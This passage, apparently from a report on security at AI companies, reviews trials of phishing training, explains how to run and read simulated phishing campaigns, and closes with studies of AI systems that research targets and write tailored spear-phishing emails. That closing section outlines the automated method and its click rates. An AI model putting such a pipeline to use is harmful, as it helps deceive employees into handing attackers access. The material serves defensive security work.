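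Outsiders also have a claim to some information about staff. Regulators, journalists and other scientists need to know who is responsible for a safety evaluation, and whom to question if it turns out to be wrong. Someone who finds a dangerous flaw in a model needs to know whom to contact. A company could easily use security as an excuse to avoid such questions.

Secrecy about staff can weaken the defence against impersonation, because people often need public contact details to verify a message through a second channel. If every company hid its staff, outsiders such as the analyst who heard from someone posing as an Anthropic employee would find this harder, and an impostor could invent an employee whom nobody could look up.

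A company can give researchers most of the credit for their work while revealing less about who has access to sensitive systems. Readers of a paper need to know who did the research, but rarely who can currently copy the model weights. The company can keep full author lists, describe contributions by scientific subject instead of by the systems people operate, and privately confirm the details of a former employee's work when that person applies for a job. Some people will lose credit, mainly the engineers who run those systems, so the company should ask them before it changes the contribution headings.

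## Deciding how far to rely on phishing training

Some convincing phishing emails will reach staff however little their company publishes about them. Phishing training should help when they do, and researchers have tested it more thoroughly than most other parts of a security awareness programme. In the largest controlled trial, training prevented roughly one click in ten. Two other large trials found no overall benefit, and in one of them the trained staff did worse. None of the three trials took place at an AI company.

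The trials that deserve the most weight randomly assigned employees to training or an untrained comparison group, then tested them in their ordinary inboxes. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied hospital staff in San Diego. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) and *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) studied staff at large companies, from accountants to shop and logistics workers. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) studied staff at a financial technology firm.

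| Trial | Staff and emails | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 staff, one email a month for eight months | 13.8% clicked | 12.0% clicked |
| Lain and colleagues, 15 months | 14,733 staff, eight emails each | 5.2% clicked | 6.1% clicked |
| Lain and colleagues, six weeks | 4,554 staff in nine groups, three emails each | 31.5% of those who entered sign-in details once did so again | 21.9% did so again |
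| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 staff, one email each | 9.8% clicked | 10.5% clicked |

Only the comparison within a row means much, because some trials used far more tempting emails than others.

### The San Diego result

In 2023, UC San Diego Health divided its staff into five groups. In the control group, anyone who clicked on a simulated phishing link saw an ordinary error page. In the other four groups, the link led to a training page. Some pages gave written advice and others used questions and answers, and both kinds could be either generic or adapted to the email containing the link.

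People often quote the result as a 1.7% lower failure rate, which could mean percentage points or a relative reduction. It means percentage points. Averaged over the ten lures, 13.76% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.04% of the trained groups. The relative effect is larger. Ho and colleagues estimated that training cut the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%), after adjusting for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures. UC San Diego's own summary, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, gives the reduction in likelihood as 2%. A reader who took that as a relative figure would understate the effect about fivefold.

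The 1.7-point average also includes people who had never seen a training page, because only those who click see one. About 10% of staff had clicked after the first month, and 56% by the end. The effect on people who had seen a page was presumably a few times larger. But an employer gets the average effect, since it can't show this kind of page to someone who doesn't click.

The choice of lure affected click rates much more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. Training made almost no difference to the click rate for the vacation email, which was 31.0% in the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% in each trained group.

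One likely reason for the small effect is that few staff read the training. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and more than three quarters within a minute. Depending on the version, 37% to 51% of sessions lasted zero seconds, though some of those may be due to browsers that block scripts. Staff completed 24% of sessions.

Staff who had finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who saw an interactive page and did not finish. The hospital chose at random who would see the interactive page, but staff chose whether to finish it, so this was not a randomised comparison. People who answer every question may be more careful with email anyway. Ho and colleagues argue that carefulness cannot be the whole explanation, because people who finished the written version did no better than those who abandoned it. This is reasonable, but finishing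 the written version only took scrolling to a button. The interactive version took real effort to finish and fewer people did so, so its finishers may have been a more unusual group. The result is a good reason to prefer an interactive page if it costs the same, but not to expect a 19% improvement from forcing everybody to finish.

The hospital also required an annual online course. Staff who had taken it within the past month failed as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. Everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and a course with a permanent benefit would produce the same result. Ho and colleagues consider a permanent benefit unlikely because earlier studies found that such knowledge fades within months. Insurers and regulators still often require annual training. Grant Ho says in the University of Chicago's *new study reveals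 gaps in common types of cybersecurity training* that these requirements probably do not provide good value in their current form. A company that has to run the course can at least keep it short.

### Trials with less encouraging results

In the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, the company chose half of its participants at random and showed them a voluntary training page whenever they fell for a test. That half clicked 3,593 times over the trial, compared with 3,087 times for the other half, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

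A survey after the trial suggested that some people may have thought a security system had just stopped a real attack. Among respondents who remembered the page, 43% agreed that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% that the company was protecting them from bad emails. This is weak evidence, because only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the survey, but the precaution takes little effort. The page should begin by stating that nothing blocked the email and that a real attacker would now have the reader's password.

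Lain and colleagues also tested warning banners in the same trial and found that they worked far better than the training. Staff who saw a short warning above the simulated emails clicked 1,427 times, about 64% less than an equally large group who saw no banner and clicked 3,964 times. The effect on real attacks could be smaller, because the company put banners only on its own tests and some staff may have learned that a banner meant a test. But even if the effect were half as large, it would still be several times that of the training in San Diego.

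The later trial by Lain and colleagues tested which part of training makes it effective. Some staff who entered their sign-in details saw a training page immediately, and others received a link to it the next morning. Another group received only a warning, copied to their manager, that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The warning contained no advice about recognising phishing, yet it worked at least as well as the training page. In interviews with 25 participants, most of those who had failed repeatedly said they had closed the page without reading it. The few who had read it already knew its advice and had still fallen for all three phishing emails. The researchers concluded that training helps by reminding people to pay attention, and that its content adds little.

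The conclusion is plausible, but the numbers behind it are small. The clearest difference between the groups was that one person in the training group fell for all three emails, compared with ten in the control group. The warning was also copied to the person's manager, so embarrassment might have produced the same effect, and the researchers acknowledge that they never tested a reminder alone. Promising staff a box of chocolates for reporting phishing did not make them less likely to fall for it.

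Timing may explain part of why the trials' results differ. Tests came at least two weeks apart in the six-week trial, which found some benefit. They came about monthly in San Diego, where the benefit was small, and about every two months on average in the trial where training backfired. If training is mainly a reminder, it should help less when tests are further apart, but the three trials also differed in many other ways.

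Rozema and Davis tested courses that staff took before the simulated email arrived. One group watched videos and took a quiz, and another also practised on sample emails. Neither group clicked less than the control group. But the firm had to train nearly everyone for compliance reasons, so the control group had only 462 people. This makes the margin of error on the difference in click rates nearly three percentage points either way. The trial could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one in San Diego, so it is weaker evidence against training than its title suggests.

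The trial does provide good evidence about how an email's difficulty affects clicks. The researchers rated each email on a scale from the US standards agency NIST, which considers how many visible flaws an email has and how well it fits the recipient's work. Click rates rose from 7.0% for easy emails to 15.0% for hard ones. Training may also have helped with the hard emails, where its estimated effect was nine or ten percentage points more favourable than on easy ones. But only about 167 members of the control group would have received a hard email if the mix was the same for everyone, so this result needs another trial before anyone relies on it. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), a smaller analysis of the same kind of training at a fintech firm, shows why. It found 37% more reporting after interactive training, but the larger trial found no significant difference.

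Compulsory training for the people who fail most often has not obviously done better. The six-week trial found no significant benefit from it, though only a few dozen people were involved. Ho and colleagues describe a study by Gordon and colleagues at an American healthcare system, in which people who had failed at least five tests took an intensive compulsory course and still failed more often than other staff. They had also failed more often before the course, so that comparison can't show whether it helped them.

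### The evidence in favour

Early results for embedded training were more promising. Kumaraguru and colleagues proposed it in 2007 on the theory that people learn best by making a mistake and getting immediate feedback. According to the literature review by Ho and colleagues, laboratory studies found that participants recognised phishing better after the training and retained what they learned for at least several days. In one early study, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the training. These studies are decent evidence that people can learn to recognise phishing when they set aside time for it, but they could not show how a busy employee, such as a nurse with forty unread emails, would respond to the same training page at work.

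Several studies outside the laboratory also favour training, with weaker designs than the randomised trials:

- Siadati and colleagues analysed eight months of tests on 19,000 employees and concluded that training helped people recognise persuasive emails. This fits the hint about hard emails at the fintech firm, but they had to estimate the effect with a statistical model because nobody had randomly assigned the training.
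- Kweon and colleagues found fewer security incidents at Korean organisations that spent more time on training. Organisations that take training seriously probably take other precautions too.
- Jensen and colleagues obtained good results in 2017 from mindfulness training in a controlled study of 355 people, which Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, include in their survey of the literature. Training people to pause makes sense if inattention is the problem, but the test came only ten days later.

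The broadest favourable evidence comes from a meta-analysis, *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024), which combined 69 studies of cybersecurity training in general. It found an average effect of *d* = 0.75, where *d* is the difference between averages as a multiple of the usual spread of individual scores. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. The effect was 1.02 for knowledge, attitudes and other things that might lead to safer behaviour, but 0.36 for behaviour itself, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80.

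Prümmer and colleagues describe this as a clear inability to change behaviour, which is too strong because the interval is compatible with both no effect and a large one. The San Diego result is about 0.06 on the same scale, using the standard formula *d* = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π. An effect of 0.36 would cut a 10% click rate to about 5.5%, and none of the three trials with more than 10,000 staff found an effect close to that size.

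Part of the gap probably comes from what the smaller studies measured. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *the way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, an account of the meta-analysis, notes that some of the 33 studies of behaviour relied on participants' own reports, and people who have just taken a course know which answers are expected. Small studies with striking results are also easier to publish. Another meta-analysis, *How effective are social engineering interventions?*, covered 19 studies with 23,146 people and found substantial differences between interventions, so the average effect doesn't reliably predict how well a particular course will work.

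### The claim of 70% fewer repeat failures

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) report in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* that employees who failed a simulated phishing test and completed a compulsory follow-up course were 70% less likely to fail again. They followed about 1,300 people for a year at 20 companies, all subsidiaries of one European holding company with shared email and training systems. The study had no untrained control group, and it does not establish who these employees were less likely to fail than.

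The 70% is the share of people who, having failed once, never failed again. Based on the study's own totals, it should be nearer 65%, since 35.5% of staff failed at least once and 23% failed exactly once. Most people who fail once do not fail again even without training. In the six-week trial by Lain and colleagues, 69% of the control group members who entered their details once did not do so again, although nobody had trained them or told them about the mistake. They had at most two more chances to fail, whereas staff at the holding company could have had nine.

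Chance alone can produce a figure like this. Suppose that every employee receives ten emails and has a 5.1% chance of failing each one, which was the study's average, and that nobody learns anything. The share of those who fail at least once and fail only once is then

10 × 0.051 × 0.949⁹ / (1 − 0.949¹⁰) ≈ 0.78.

So 78% would "not repeat" the mistake. The real figure was lower, probably because some people are consistently more likely to click than others. Hydari and colleagues found this pattern at a large university.

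A better argument for the programme is that the failure rate fell from 8.5% in January, before the training began, to an average of 4.2% in the last three months. Training may well have contributed, but the emails changed during the year. Failure rates for individual templates ranged from zero to 36%, so a different mix of emails could have caused some or all of the fall. The study's benchmark for a good result, 4.1%, comes from KnowBe4, which sells security training, and its customers' click rates also depend on how difficult their tests are.

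The figures for new staff are more useful. New employees made up less than 10% of the workforce when they joined but about a quarter of the failures, so they failed at least three times as often as their colleagues. They may have lacked training or not known what the company's real emails looked like. AI companies that are hiring quickly should brief people in their first week and show them examples of real company emails.

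A vendor that quotes a large reduction should be able to show what happened to similar staff who received the same emails without the training. It should also account for everyone who started, because leaving out people who never finished the course can easily produce an impressive figure. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends a diagram of how many people were assigned, trained, followed up and analysed, because it shows which departments were excluded afterwards and which employees left midway.

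### How quickly the benefit fades

In the studies that Ho and colleagues reviewed, scores on security quizzes rose after training and returned to their earlier level within four or five months. One study found that the improvement was gone after a month. Lain and colleagues cite an estimate that the effect of phishing exercises lasts 10 to 30 days. On these figures, an annual course provides some benefit for one to five months of the year.

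Quizzes measure knowledge, but people who know the advice still click on phishing links when they are busy. If alertness fades faster than knowledge, a two-minute monthly reminder may achieve more than an hour-long yearly course, in less than half the time. No large trial has compared the two. Monthly exercises did not seem to tire staff in San Diego, where people completed 23% of their first training sessions and 24% of later ones, though very few paid much attention even at the start.

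### An attacker needs only one success

As the earlier example of 200 employees showed, a lower click rate gives limited protection against a lure sent to many people. The same calculation works for the smaller groups that spies tend to target. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of clicking, the probability that at least one clicks is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose training lowers *p* from 10% to 8.3%, the same absolute reduction as in San Diego. The last column shows trained staff facing a lure as tempting as the vacation email.

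| Number of targets | Untrained, 10% each | Trained, 8.3% each | Trained, tempting lure, 30% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8.3% | 30% |
| 3 | 27% | 23% | 66% |
| 10 | 65% | 58% | 97% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 98.7% | over 99.9% |

With ten targets, training lowers the attacker's chance of success from about 65% to 58%. Emailing two more people brings it back to 65%. A more tempting email helps the attacker more than extra targets do, since three tempting emails to trained staff work as well as ten ordinary ones to untrained staff.

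Recipients' clicks are rarely fully independent, as the formula assumes. If one recipient recognises the email and warns the others, the later targets are safer than the formula implies. The quality of the lure also affects all recipients at once. Suppose half of an attacker's lures fool 1% of recipients and the other half fool 19%. The average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one click from ten people falls to about 49%, because the weak lures usually fool nobody. A click is also only the first step of an attack. In the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, about 73% of clicks led to a dangerous action, such as entering a password.

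Training still has some value, because a 1.7-point reduction across thousands of emails prevents some incidents and a short course is cheap. But an hour-long course for 2,000 employees takes about one person's working year, and the company should compare the result with what else that time and money could buy. Ho and colleagues think technical measures, such as hardware sign-in keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site, would probably give a better return. Whatever the company buys, it should assume that somebody will click and make sure that one click does not give an attacker the model weights.

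### What carries over to AI researchers

No trial described here tested AI researchers as a group, and Lain and colleagues doubted whether their results would apply to software engineering companies. AI staff may know more about how phishing works, but if the main problem is inattention, that knowledge will not help them much on a day with two hundred emails. In the 15-month trial, office staff who used computers all day were not significantly less likely to fall for phishing than colleagues who rarely used them.

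The most successful of the 31 emails in the study by Tóth and colleagues was a fake notification from Jira, a program that software teams use to track their work. It claimed a named person had mentioned the recipient, and 36% of recipients fell for it. The email went to only two of the 30 groups, probably fewer than 100 people, so the exact rate is uncertain. But it is the kind of email that an engineer opens many times a day without thinking.

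Training could work better at some AI companies than it did in these trials, for two reasons. First, most staff in the untrained groups had taken security courses in earlier years, so the trials mainly measured the benefit of additional training. A young company that has never trained anyone might gain more from its first course. Second, the training concentrated on recognising suspicious emails. None of the trials tested the separate skill of confirming a sender's identity through a second channel before first opening a link. Their disappointing results therefore don't count against teaching researchers to do this, though no trial has shown that it works.

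Other features of the trials could make training look more effective than it would be against a spy. The companies mostly sent the sort of email criminals send to a whole workforce, and Lain and colleagues deliberately avoided messages written for one person. Nobody tested an approach like TA419's, which began with a harmless invitation and sent the link only after a reply. The trials also provide no estimate of how well training helps staff resist someone who wants a conversation, a friendship or a consulting arrangement, because click rates can't measure that.

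An AI company would struggle to fill these gaps alone. A trial with one email per person needs about 4,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 8.3%. Sending each person several emails would reduce that number somewhat, but a company with 2,000 employees would probably still be too small. Several AI companies could run the same trial and pool the results, preferably with emails modelled on the approaches their researchers have reported.

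## Running simulated phishing and reading the results

The training that accompanies simulated phishing emails has done little in trials, but most companies will keep running the simulations because customers and regulators ask for them and managers want a figure to track. That figure depends heavily on how the company runs the campaign.

### Purpose and approval

A simulated phishing campaign can measure how many staff fall for a certain kind of email, give them practice in reporting, or satisfy an outside requirement. Measurement requires surprise and random assignment, which practice doesn't, and an auditor may want little more than proof that the test took place. A company that doesn't choose between these aims tends to end up with a click rate it doesn't know how to use.

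For *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources*, Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues (2023) spent five months inside TruckCorp, their name for a European company with more than 30,000 employees, while it chose a supplier of phishing simulations. After a phishing email let malware in over Christmas 2019, the company's leadership had ordered regular tests. Customers and a security certification also required training. The researchers concluded that meeting outside standards was a major motive, and a stronger one than helping employees learn.

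Preparations at TruckCorp took at least 1,794.5 working hours before the company-wide launch, or about €54,000 in salaries, excluding the supplier's fee. The plan listed 16 departments and teams to involve but omitted four others. The legal department had to check whether the emails could use other companies' brands. The mail team's filters would have blocked the sender addresses that the security team wanted to use. The service desk had the most reason to worry, because an earlier pilot with about 500 users had produced roughly 500 support tickets a month.

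A young AI company with one office and one working language should need far fewer hours, but it still needs approval from legal, data protection, the mail administrators, whoever answers the reports and, if it has one, the works council.

### Choosing a lure and rating its difficulty

Simulated phishing emails copied from ordinary criminal ones are easy to produce and test how staff handle the most common attacks. Imitations of internal messages usually get more clicks, but may also teach people to distrust their own HR department. For AI researchers, a fake invitation to review a paper would be closer to the approaches spies have used, though someone has to write it well.

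Some lures are cruel, and companies sometimes rule them out. TruckCorp's project team dropped fake bonuses and fake data protection policies after business units objected to them. The suppliers had argued that real attackers would use such lures. This is true, but a company hardly needs a test to learn that people open emails about their pay, and employees who clicked would find out that there was no bonus. The fintech firm that Rozema and Davis studied ruled out distressing stories, such as a family emergency.

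*Phake Phishing*, by the security company Sophos, calls it unfair to use personal information scraped from social media in simulated phishing. That is awkward for AI companies, because their attackers use this information. A reasonable compromise is to use professional facts, such as the title of someone's paper, and leave out family, health and money.

The team should then rate the lure. The usual tool is the NIST scale that Rozema and Davis used, called the Phish Scale. Dawkins and Jacobs (2023), in *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, explain it step by step:

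1. Count the visible cues that might give the email away, using a list of 23 kinds, such as spelling mistakes, disguised links and generic greetings. Every instance counts. Up to eight cues is "few", nine to 14 is "some", and 15 or more is "many".
2. Score how well the story fits the recipients. Four elements each get an even number from 0 to 8, and the rater adds them up. A fifth score, for earlier training or warnings about such emails, is subtracted. A total of 10 or less is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong.
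3. Look up the combination in a table. Few cues with a strong fit make an email "very difficult" to detect, and many cues with a weak fit make it "least difficult".

In an invented example, a research team gets one email announcing a prize and another, sent in the week of a conference deadline, about a comment on a shared draft.

| | Prize | Comment on a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Visible cues | 17 (many) | 5 (few) |
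| Resembles a normal work process | 0 | 8 |
| Relevant to the recipients' work | 0 | 8 |
| Fits current events | 2 | 6 |
| Causes worry about not clicking | 2 | 4 |
| Earlier training or warnings (subtracted) | 6 | 2 |
| Fit with recipients | −2 (weak) | 24 (strong) |
| Difficulty | Least difficult | Very difficult |

Suppose a company with 1,000 employees sends the comment email in January and the prize email in June. If they drew the same click rates as the fintech firm's hard and easy emails (15.0% and 7.0%), clicks would fall from 150 to 70. The security team could report that it had more than halved the click rate, even though nobody had learned anything. If the order were reversed, a real improvement could look like a failure.

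The scale is coarse, so correcting one spelling mistake can move an email with a medium fit from "moderately difficult" to "very difficult" by reducing its cues from nine to eight. The training score is a bigger problem when measuring whether training works. An email with ten cues and a fit of 20 is very difficult. If staff then take a course and the rater gives that training a score of 6, the fit falls to 14 and the same email becomes moderately difficult. The new rating is based on the assumption that the course worked, which is what the company is trying to measure. For comparisons over time, the rater should keep the training score fixed.

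### Random assignment and an untrained group

A company can largely avoid the problem of lures differing in difficulty by choosing at random who receives which lure. Half the staff might get lure A in March and lure B in September, and the other half the reverse. Both months then contain the same mix, so the choice of emails can't explain a change in the average. Rozema and Davis randomized within each department, which also prevents one group from ending up with most of the engineers.

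Tóth and colleagues randomly divided staff into 30 groups, partly to make it harder for people to warn each other. This gives a cleaner measure of individual judgement. But in a real attack the company wants people to warn each other, so the result will make the workforce look more vulnerable than it is.

To learn whether training helped, the company also needs people who have not had it. If everyone must take the course, the company can delay it for a randomly chosen group, as the fintech firm did, and test both groups before the second group takes it. With 2,000 employees split evenly and a click rate near 10%, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.6 percentage points, narrow enough to check a supplier's promise to halve the click rate.

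### Why people who click once often click again

Without such a group, employers tend to look at what people do after clicking and seeing the feedback page. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, show that this can be badly misleading. They analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails that a large research university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff in 17 campaigns between June 2016 and February 2020. Anyone who clicked immediately saw an educational page.

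After clicking on a simulated phishing email, 20.04% of people clicked on the next one they received, compared with 9.25% after an email they had not clicked on. People differ in how readily they click, so this gap does not show that the training page people see after clicking doubled the risk. Nor does it follow that the page worked because 80% of the people who saw it did not click the next time.

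To see why, suppose that in a workforce of 1,000, 200 people always have a 30% chance of clicking and 800 always have a 5% chance, whatever emails or training pages they see. On the first test, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second click. On the next test, 18 of those 60 and two of those 40 click again, or 20%. Among the 900 who did not click the first time, 42 from the first group and 38 from the second click, or 8.9%. These rates are almost the same as the university's, even though the training in this example had no effect.

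Hydari and colleagues made two corrections. One gives more weight to clicks that a person's history made unlikely, so that clickers and non-clickers have similar records. The other estimates each person's lasting tendency to click from details such as their first result, department and job status. The estimated combined effect of a click and the page that followed it depended greatly on the method.

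| Method | Change in the chance of clicking on the next email |
|---|---|
| Comparing each person with their own average | −8.8 points |
| Correcting for neither | +11.6 points |
| Correcting for history | +9.8 points |
| Correcting for lasting differences | +1.4 points |
| Correcting for both | +7.1 points |

The negative figure is a statistical artefact. Each person received only about ten emails, so using one of their clicks as the starting point leaves fewer clicks for the other emails, and their response to the next email looks like an improvement. A supplier using this method could report a large benefit in good faith, even if its logs contained no evidence of one.

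Hydari and colleagues think the true effect lies between 1.4 and 7.1 points. The lower end seems more likely, because the higher estimate wrongly includes any stable differences between people that the correction missed. They calculate that stable differences may account for 85% to 90% of the apparent effect.

Even 1.4 points is an increase, so clicking and then seeing the page apparently made people slightly more likely to click again. Since everyone who clicked saw a page, the study can't separate the effect of clicking from the effect of the page. In San Diego, where some people saw only an error message, Ho and colleagues found that training pages slightly reduced clicking.

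The effect of a click also depended on how many persuasive features, such as urgency or authority, the next email shared with the one clicked. It was about 4.1 points when they shared none and 11.1 points when they shared all of them. Repeating one kind of lure will therefore tend to catch the same people, and the company will learn less about everyone else.

### The feedback page

Some of the university's pages did better than others. A click that led to a page with none of the features Hydari and colleagues examined raised the chance of another click by about 6.2 percentage points. The increase was about 1.3 points when the page explained which emotion or mental shortcut the email had exploited, and about 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero, when it also urged the reader to report such emails. Pages with a marked-up copy of the email, probably the most familiar format, did slightly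 worse than pages without one.

These differences are suggestive, but nobody had assigned the pages at random. Each of the 17 emails had its own page, and the explanations of emotion appeared only after emails that aroused curiosity. People who clicked on those emails were less likely to click again anyway, so the emails themselves may explain some of the differences. Adding two sentences to a page takes little work, and a company with enough staff could test them by randomly showing each person one of two versions.

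People who spent between 20 and 290 seconds on the page were somewhat more likely to click again than those who left within ten seconds or let it time out (8.0 points versus 6.9). Hydari and colleagues suggest that a friendly page with no consequences may teach people that clicking is safe. The two groups may also have differed from the start, since staff chose how long to stay.

### Records and follow-up

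TruckCorp's security team wanted to know which employees had clicked, to find weak spots and offer specific training. This conflicted with European data protection rules, and one supplier advertised that it would not identify individuals to its customers. Fully anonymous results are the safest for staff but make it impossible to follow people from one campaign to the next. Replacing names with codes is usually a good compromise if managers cannot look up the codes. A list of people who click easily would be very useful to a spy, which gives an AI company a further reason to keep these records briefly and guard them well.

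The logs also contain errors. Security software often opens links automatically, which counts as a click, and someone who phones the help desk about a suspicious email may not count as having reported it. To estimate how many clicks are automatic, the team should send a test email to a few accounts that nobody reads and count the clicks.

At the university, the security team wanted stiffer penalties for people who kept clicking. The trial by Lain and colleagues, in which warnings were copied to managers, suggests that penalties may reduce clicks. But an employee who expects punishment has a reason to hide a real mistake, and that could harm the company far more than a failed test. If the tendency to click is mostly stable, it makes more sense to protect repeat clickers with stronger sign-in methods or to change how they work. A recruiter who opens 60 strangers' CVs a week may be failing tests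 because of the job.

### The dispute over surprise tests

Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024), written by its security staff, bluntly criticises surprise phishing tests, which the company itself has to run. FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, requires phishing tests every year. Its guidance has companies switch off or bypass their usual email defences for the test, so the results exaggerate the risk. An attacker could later exploit any exception that someone forgets to remove. According to Google, the tests also create thousands of needless reports for the response team and make employees feel tricked, which reduces the trust that the security team will need in a real emergency.

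Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Stress*, surveyed staff at a manufacturer that had sent an unannounced phishing test to more than 16,000 people. The 309 respondents who had clicked rated their stress at 5.40 out of 10, compared with 3.39 for the 99 who had reported the email. They were also less confident about handling phishing, at 3.56 out of 5 compared with 4.10. One wrote of feeling "worthless within the company".

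The stress gap is less alarming than it looks, because much of it may come from the relief of passing, helped by a pop-up message that congratulated those who reported the email. Those who clicked were about as stressed after the test as on an average working day, which they rated at 5.50, while those who reported were well below their usual 4.81. People who clicked did say they felt slightly more stressed than before, but nobody had measured their stress or confidence beforehand. Only about 5% of those who clicked or reported took the survey, so it can't show how common severe distress was.

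Employees also viewed the campaign more favourably than the critics might expect. Of the 268 people who gave a usable answer to the open questions, 83.6% called it effective, and all 21 employees whom the researchers interviewed saw it as positive. This is decent evidence that a surprise test need not turn employees against their security team, but it is no evidence that the test worked, since employees have no way of knowing whether it did.

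Defenders of the tests argue that a company needs to measure its exposure and that people remember what they practise. *Simulated Phishing Tests Matter*, published by KnowBe4, which sells such tests, cites research in which students who tested themselves retained over 85% of what they had learned, compared with half for those who only restudied it. But those students knew they were taking a test. Most people who receive a simulated phishing email don't click, and many never find out that it was simulated. The argument about measurement is stronger, because a company can't learn how staff react to an unexpected phishing email without sending them one. Companies with compliance duties may have to run tests, in which case they can only choose how.

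### Announced drills

Google's alternative is an email that is openly labelled as phishing and asks the recipient to report it. The email explains what a real phishing email might request, links to advice and gives the steps for reporting. The security team records how many people complete the exercise, how soon the first report arrives, and how many reports have arrived after one, four, eight and 24 hours. This gives auditors their figures without deceiving employees.

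A drill like this gives everyone practice, whereas a surprise test mainly teaches those who click. It will reveal a broken reporting button or an employee who has never seen one. It can't show whether people would recognise a real attack, and they will report the email faster than they would a real one because they don't have to work out that it is suspicious. Google offers no trial showing that drills lead to faster reports of real phishing. It also says that, because of its engineering, it has hardly had to worry about password phishing for nearly a decade. It can therefore give up surprise tests more easily than a company with weaker sign-in methods.

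A company can announce the programme without announcing each email. CREST's *Phishing Your Staff*, a guide from a British security research centre, advises against running simulations in secret or designing them to catch people out. An AI company could reasonably hold an announced drill for everyone twice a year for practice, and one randomised surprise test for measurement. Before the surprise test, it would tell staff that a test will come at some point, what it will record and who will see the results.

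### Signs of a misleading programme

A manager who sees only a falling line on a chart should ask how the security team produced it. Several things should raise doubts:

- The report does not give the difficulty of each lure. Rozema and Davis warn that a company with a target of around 2% may be able to reach it simply by sending easy emails.
- The chart shows clicks but not reports. At the manufacturer, about 27% of recipients clicked and 18% reported the email. The other 55% did neither, and on a chart of clicks alone, somebody who never opened the email counts as a success.
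- The staff being compared have changed. If a company hires 300 people in spring and tests them for the first time in June, the click rate may rise although nobody has become more careless.
- Nobody checks what happens to genuine email. Researchers who stop answering unfamiliar people will do very well on phishing tests, and will also miss invitations, collaborators and job candidates.

Even honestly reported results cover only what the software records, usually clicks, downloads and typed passwords. They don't show how staff would respond to someone who patiently befriends them. Testing this realistically would require the company to befriend its own staff under a false name, which would be much crueller than a fake bonus offer. Discussing a written scenario with staff is a better option, although it shows only what people say they would do.

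## Preparing for AI-written messages, cloned voices and fake video calls

Most simulated phishing emails are templates sent to many people at once, because for years most real phishing emails were as well. AI now lets an attacker write a different email to every recipient. It can also research the recipient, keep up a correspondence in almost any language, imitate a colleague's voice and put a colleague's face on a live video call.

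Skilled people could already write tailored emails and impersonate others by phone. AI has mainly made this cheaper. An email that took several minutes of skilled work now costs a few cents to produce. AI has also made much training obsolete, particularly advice to look for flaws in a message, a voice or a face.

### Emails written for one person

In the best-known experiment, run in 2024, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people at and around universities and told them to expect marketing emails, without mentioning phishing (*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, 2026). They randomly divided the participants into four groups. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary spam email, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% when people could correct the AI's work.

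These results only loosely support the common summary that AI matched human experts. Each group had about 25 people, so the true rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI wrote one for each person. A formatting accident changed how the link looked in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of those recipients clicked, compared with about 38% of the other 13. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), GPT-4's emails did clearly worse than emails people wrote using an expert method (30–44% against 69–79%).

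*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger field experiment, which gives employers a better idea of what to expect. The researchers tested 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The university had told staff that a phishing exercise was coming, but not when. Given only an employee's email address, the researchers' software searched the web, summarised what it found, chose a plausible sender and wrote an email, typically a conference invitation or a proposal to collaborate. It found public information on 52% of staff.

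| Email | Number sent | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Tailored by a researcher | 100 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring emails with AI almost tripled the click rate. This overstates the effect, because most people who received generic emails had no public information about them, and they may differ from colleagues who do. About 600 people with public information also received a generic email, and roughly 6% of them clicked. Compared with that group, tailoring increased the click rate by a factor of about 1.7.

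The researcher did much better than the AI while spending only seven minutes on each person. But the AI models were small, ran on the team's own hardware, and were well behind the best models even then. An attacker with a current model would probably come closer to the researcher's result.

The AI's tailored emails were least effective on the people with the most public information about them. Only 6.3% of these people clicked, hardly more than the 5% to 6% who clicked on a generic email. Among people with less public information, over 12% clicked on a tailored email. The models tended to paraphrase and drift off the subject when given a long profile, while a short one left them with two or three concrete facts to use. A better model may not have this weakness, but for now the result suggests that an employee with a single staff page needs the training as much as a well-known researcher does.

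Personalizing a phishing email seems to make people less suspicious of it. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails that drew on public social media posts, and the more personal an email seemed, the less suspicious they found it. They were judging sample emails in a study, which is easier than noticing a phishing email at work.

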